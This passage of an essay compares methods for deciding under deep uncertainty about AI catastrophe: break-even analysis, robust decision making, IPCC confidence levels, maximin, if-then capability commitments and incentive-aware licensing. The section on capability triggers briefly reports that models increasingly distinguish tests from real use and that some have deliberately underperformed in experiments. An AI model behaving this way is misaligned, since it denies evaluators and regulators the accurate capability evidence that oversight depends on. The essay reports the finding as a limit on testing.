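| Boeing 737-700 | $1,075 million | one every 5.25 years |

This is close to calculating a threshold probability, but it combines the frequency of attacks with the share that the scanners stop. If the scanners stop half of the attacks that would succeed without them, they are worth their cost only if bombers could otherwise destroy an aircraft every 2.6 to 11.8 years.

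TSA doesn't estimate how often that would happen. It lists four plots between December 2001 and May 2012, or about one every three years, but scanners would probably prevent attacks less often than that. The two men who tried to set off bombs on board both failed without body scanners, and another plot hid explosives in printer cartridges, which a passenger scanner would not have found. *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (Harper, Mueller and Stewart 2013), the Cato Institute's response to the proposal, cited independent studies that found the scanners cost far more than they are worth, even if they work.

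Other omissions understate the scanners' benefits. TSA left out the wider economic damage from an attack, though it quoted the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's remark that fear is "a real social cost". If that damage were as large as the direct loss, the scanners would need to avert only one attack every 10.5 to 47 years to break even. Nobody can check afterwards whether they did, because averted attacks can't be measured. The Mercatus Center made the same objection to another TSA rule.

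In Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to analyse their rules. OMB issued a new version in 2023 but rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The guidance that TSA followed therefore applies again. Under that guidance, an agency that can't quantify most of a rule's benefits should ask how small they could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. For rules with yearly effects above $1 billion, agencies should also formally analyse uncertainty, using probability distributions where possible. Where the science is too uncertain for that, they may present several plausible scenarios without saying how likely each one is.

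Break-even analysis works for Light because the policymaker's whole range lies above its threshold of 0.05%. The threshold for choosing between Light and Strict is about 12.5%, which is inside her range, so the analysis leaves that decision to her. TSA's officials were in a weaker position because they published a threshold with no range to compare it with. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* suggests using a computer model of terrorism risk to fill that gap, and tries the idea on a rule about border documents.

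### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each a different combination of things that nobody can predict. They don't estimate how likely each future is. They then look for conditions shared by the futures in which the plan does badly. These conditions suggest how to change the plan, and the analysts test the revised plan in the same futures. The people responsible need to ask only at the end whether the remaining failures are likely enough to be worth paying to avoid.

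In 2010, Lempert and David Groves described one application, at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. Nobody could say how much drier the climate there would become. The simulations showed that the agency's plan could become very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water by more than expected, and less rain soaked into the local groundwater. The analysts then changed the plan so that the agency would monitor its supplies and invest more if it saw a shortage coming, which eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes. Expanding groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, while keeping the option to do more later, eliminated over 80%.

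Those percentages are shares of simulated futures, not probabilities, and they would have been different if the analysts had simulated more dry futures. But the agency could see what would make its plan fail, and how to improve it, before anyone agreed on how likely a dry future was.

The policymaker can treat her own policies in the same way. Suppose she decides that a policy fails at any probability of catastrophe where its expected loss is more than 20 higher than that of the better option, Light or Strict. Light then fails above about 17.5%, and Strict fails below about 7.5%. So she considers a plan that starts with Light and switches to Strict if a warning sign appears.

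Assume that the sign appears in 90% of cases where doing nothing would lead to a catastrophe, early enough for Strict to have its full effect, and in 10% of cases where it wouldn't. If a catastrophe is coming, the expected loss is 800.1 under Light and 450 under Strict. If none is coming, the policies cost 0.1 and 50. The plan's expected loss is therefore

p(0.9 × 450 + 0.1 × 800.1) + (1 − p)(0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 5.1 + 480p.

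The plan fails only if p is above about 81%. Light is still better if p is below about 1.6%, and Strict is still better if p is above about 56%, so all three are E-admissible and a policymaker still needs a decision rule to choose among them. The plan's largest regret is about 27, compared with 49.5 for Strict and 310.1 for Light, so a policymaker who uses minimax regret would choose the plan.

Of the methods governments use, this one is probably the best suited to such a wide range, because its users don't have to narrow the range before they start. But it requires a model, which is hard to build for AI catastrophe. The water agency could build one from records of rainfall and demand, whereas the 90% and 10% in the policymaker's calculation are guesses about warning signs that nobody has tested.

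### Ranges with a confidence level

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, separates how likely something is from how good the evidence is. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Confidence ranges from very low to very high, depending on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees.

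The two ends of a range can have different levels of confidence. In its 2021 report, the IPCC estimated that if carbon dioxide doubled, the planet would very likely warm by 2°C to 5°C eventually. It had high confidence in the lower figure but only medium confidence in the upper one. The report also mentions dangers outside its main ranges. With very high emissions, the IPCC expected the sea to rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, but said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. It had low confidence in that figure because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough.

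The policymaker could state how confident she is in each end of her range. She might be more confident that the risk is at least 0.1% than that it could be as high as 90%. Saying so would show readers which figure is better supported, but she would still need to decide how much confidence is enough to act on.

The philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill have proposed that the IPCC's readers can hold several ranges, one inside another, with more confidence in the wider ones, and use a wider range when more is at stake. Suppose the policymaker has medium confidence in a range of 2% to 10% and high confidence in 0.1% to 90%. Light is better than Strict throughout the narrow range, but the wide range doesn't settle the choice. Because the stakes in a catastrophe are extremely high, she would presumably have to use the wide range and give up the answer she got from the narrow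 one. For smaller decisions, such as which AI research to fund first, she could use the narrow range.

### Planning for the worst case

When regulators can't estimate a probability, they may want to use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, discusses when they should in *Maximin* (2020). He calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, because eliminating one remote danger can cost more than it is worth.

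Sunstein allows exceptions. Some worst cases are so bad, or so likely, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies eliminating them, as with Light. The worst-case rule makes a difference only when ordinary analysis gives no answer, as with Strict. He thinks the rule may be reasonable if extreme outcomes are unusually probable compared with moderately bad ones, or if nobody can assign probabilities at all. Even then he hesitates if the precaution is very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains, which he calls "miracles" and regards as the mirror image of worst cases.

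Strict costs a twentieth of what a catastrophe would, which a society could presumably bear, but the policy table leaves out any benefits that slower AI development would delay. If AI could greatly lengthen people's lives, as in some of the models by Jones and Bostrom, those benefits might be large enough for Sunstein's warning about miracles to apply. Under his exceptions, the case for Strict is therefore fairly good if it only adds safety checks, but weaker if it prevents most of AI's medical uses.

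Sunstein raises a more basic objection in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. A strong precautionary principle requires governments to avoid any action that might cause serious harm, but doing nothing might cause serious harm too. For example, genetically modified crops might damage the environment, but banning them might leave people without cheaper and more nutritious food. Taken literally, the principle forbids both growing the crops and banning them. Sunstein thinks it seems to offer guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

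With AI, too, one official can call for a pause as a precaution against losing control of AI, while another opposes it as a precaution against the pause backfiring. If the worst cases are extinction on one side and delayed medical progress on the other, someone who thinks extinction is far worse can still rank them. But if restrictions might also make extinction more likely, extinction is the worst case on both sides, and comparing worst cases can't settle the dispute.

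### Measures triggered by what a model can do

Governments face a similar problem with the timing of AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, and one that waits may leave people unprotected. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes a way to delay part of the decision.

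An if-then commitment specifies in advance what a company will do if its AI reaches a certain capability. For example, if tests find that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the company will tighten its security, limit access and monitor use. No one has to estimate the probability of an attack first. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of them built around such commitments. OpenAI's framework at the end of that year required the company to halt development of a model at its "Critical" level until the safeguards were good enough. Meta's framework ruled out releasing a high-risk model and required the company to stop developing a critical one.

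Several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 without proof that a model had crossed a threshold, because they couldn't rule out that one had. Under this approach, stronger safeguards apply until a company can show that its model is below the threshold. The decision therefore depends more on how uncertain the company is than on how dangerous the model is, so better tests could lead a company to relax its safeguards as well as to tighten them.

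The US government has also acted on the basis of what AI models can do. It asked OpenAI to limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess the model's capabilities, and OpenAI released the model to the public in July 2026. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model until January. It also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use significantly more capable models to help improve future ones. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI then set its own limits, which gave the government no role.

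The policymaker's plan to start with Light and switch to Strict is an if-then commitment. People with very different estimates might accept such a plan because it costs only somewhat more than the policy each of them prefers. At 0.1% it costs about 5 more than Light, and at 90% it costs about 27 more than Strict.

These results depend on how well the test works. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. If the warning sign appeared in only 10% of cases whether or not a catastrophe was coming, the plan's expected loss at 90% would rise from 437 to 689, compared with 410 for Strict. If it appeared half the time in both cases, the plan would be no better than tossing a coin between Light and Strict. The switch also has to happen in time. New models can appear within months, whereas major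 laws usually take years, so a legislature would have to pass Strict in advance, to take effect when triggered.

Somebody also has to choose the trigger. Bengio and colleagues note that the companies' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power use. A company that stops at one capability but not at a lesser one has still judged how dangerous each is, without stating a number. Outsiders can rarely check whether companies keep these commitments, since no standard external audits exist. The voluntary safety pact that six rival laboratories signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't require outside audits either, according to Linford.

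### Rules that companies can't evade by mixing models

A regulator who relies on tests also has to expect companies to try to get around them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* uses credal sets to work out which rules she can enforce when she can see how a system behaves but not how it works. Under the proposed scheme, a company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence that limits its earnings according to its test results. The regulator wants licences under which a company that breaks the rule can't expect to recover its fee, while every company that complies can expect a profit.

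Suppose the rule allows an error rate of at most 10% on each of two tasks. Model G makes no errors on one task but 18% on the other, and model H does the reverse, so both break the rule. A company that sends each request to G or H with equal probability has an error rate of 9% on both tasks, so it complies without having improved either model.

The regulator can't solve this by redesigning the licence. The company's expected earnings from the mixture are the average of its expected earnings from G and from H. If neither G nor H would recover the fee, the mixture wouldn't either, and neither would an honest company whose single model produced the same test results. The regulator must therefore either let in a model that breaks the rule or keep out a company that obeys it.

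The paper proves that suitable licences exist exactly when the forbidden probability distributions of test results form a closed and convex credal set. Convexity means that any mixture of forbidden distributions is also forbidden. A checklist usually doesn't meet this condition, because a system breaks the rule by failing any one item, and a mixture of systems that fail different items may pass them all. The regulator can extend the ban to every mixture, but this excludes some honest companies. Alternatively, she can limit a weighted average of the results, but a company can then offset a dangerous result on one task with a good result on another.

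In one experiment, the regulator wanted image classifiers to identify birds without relying on the background. The entry fee was 15, and a licence could pay at most 250. A model trained to handle unusual backgrounds earned the maximum, while one that relied on the usual backgrounds never recovered its fee.

The policymaker could use this method whatever she thinks the probability of catastrophe is, because the credal set contains possible test results, not probabilities of catastrophe. It would help her enforce a trigger once she had chosen one. But the licences work only by making violations unprofitable, so they would not deter a company that expected to gain more from using a dangerous model privately than from selling it. The theorem also does not determine whether the limit in the example should be 10% or 1%.
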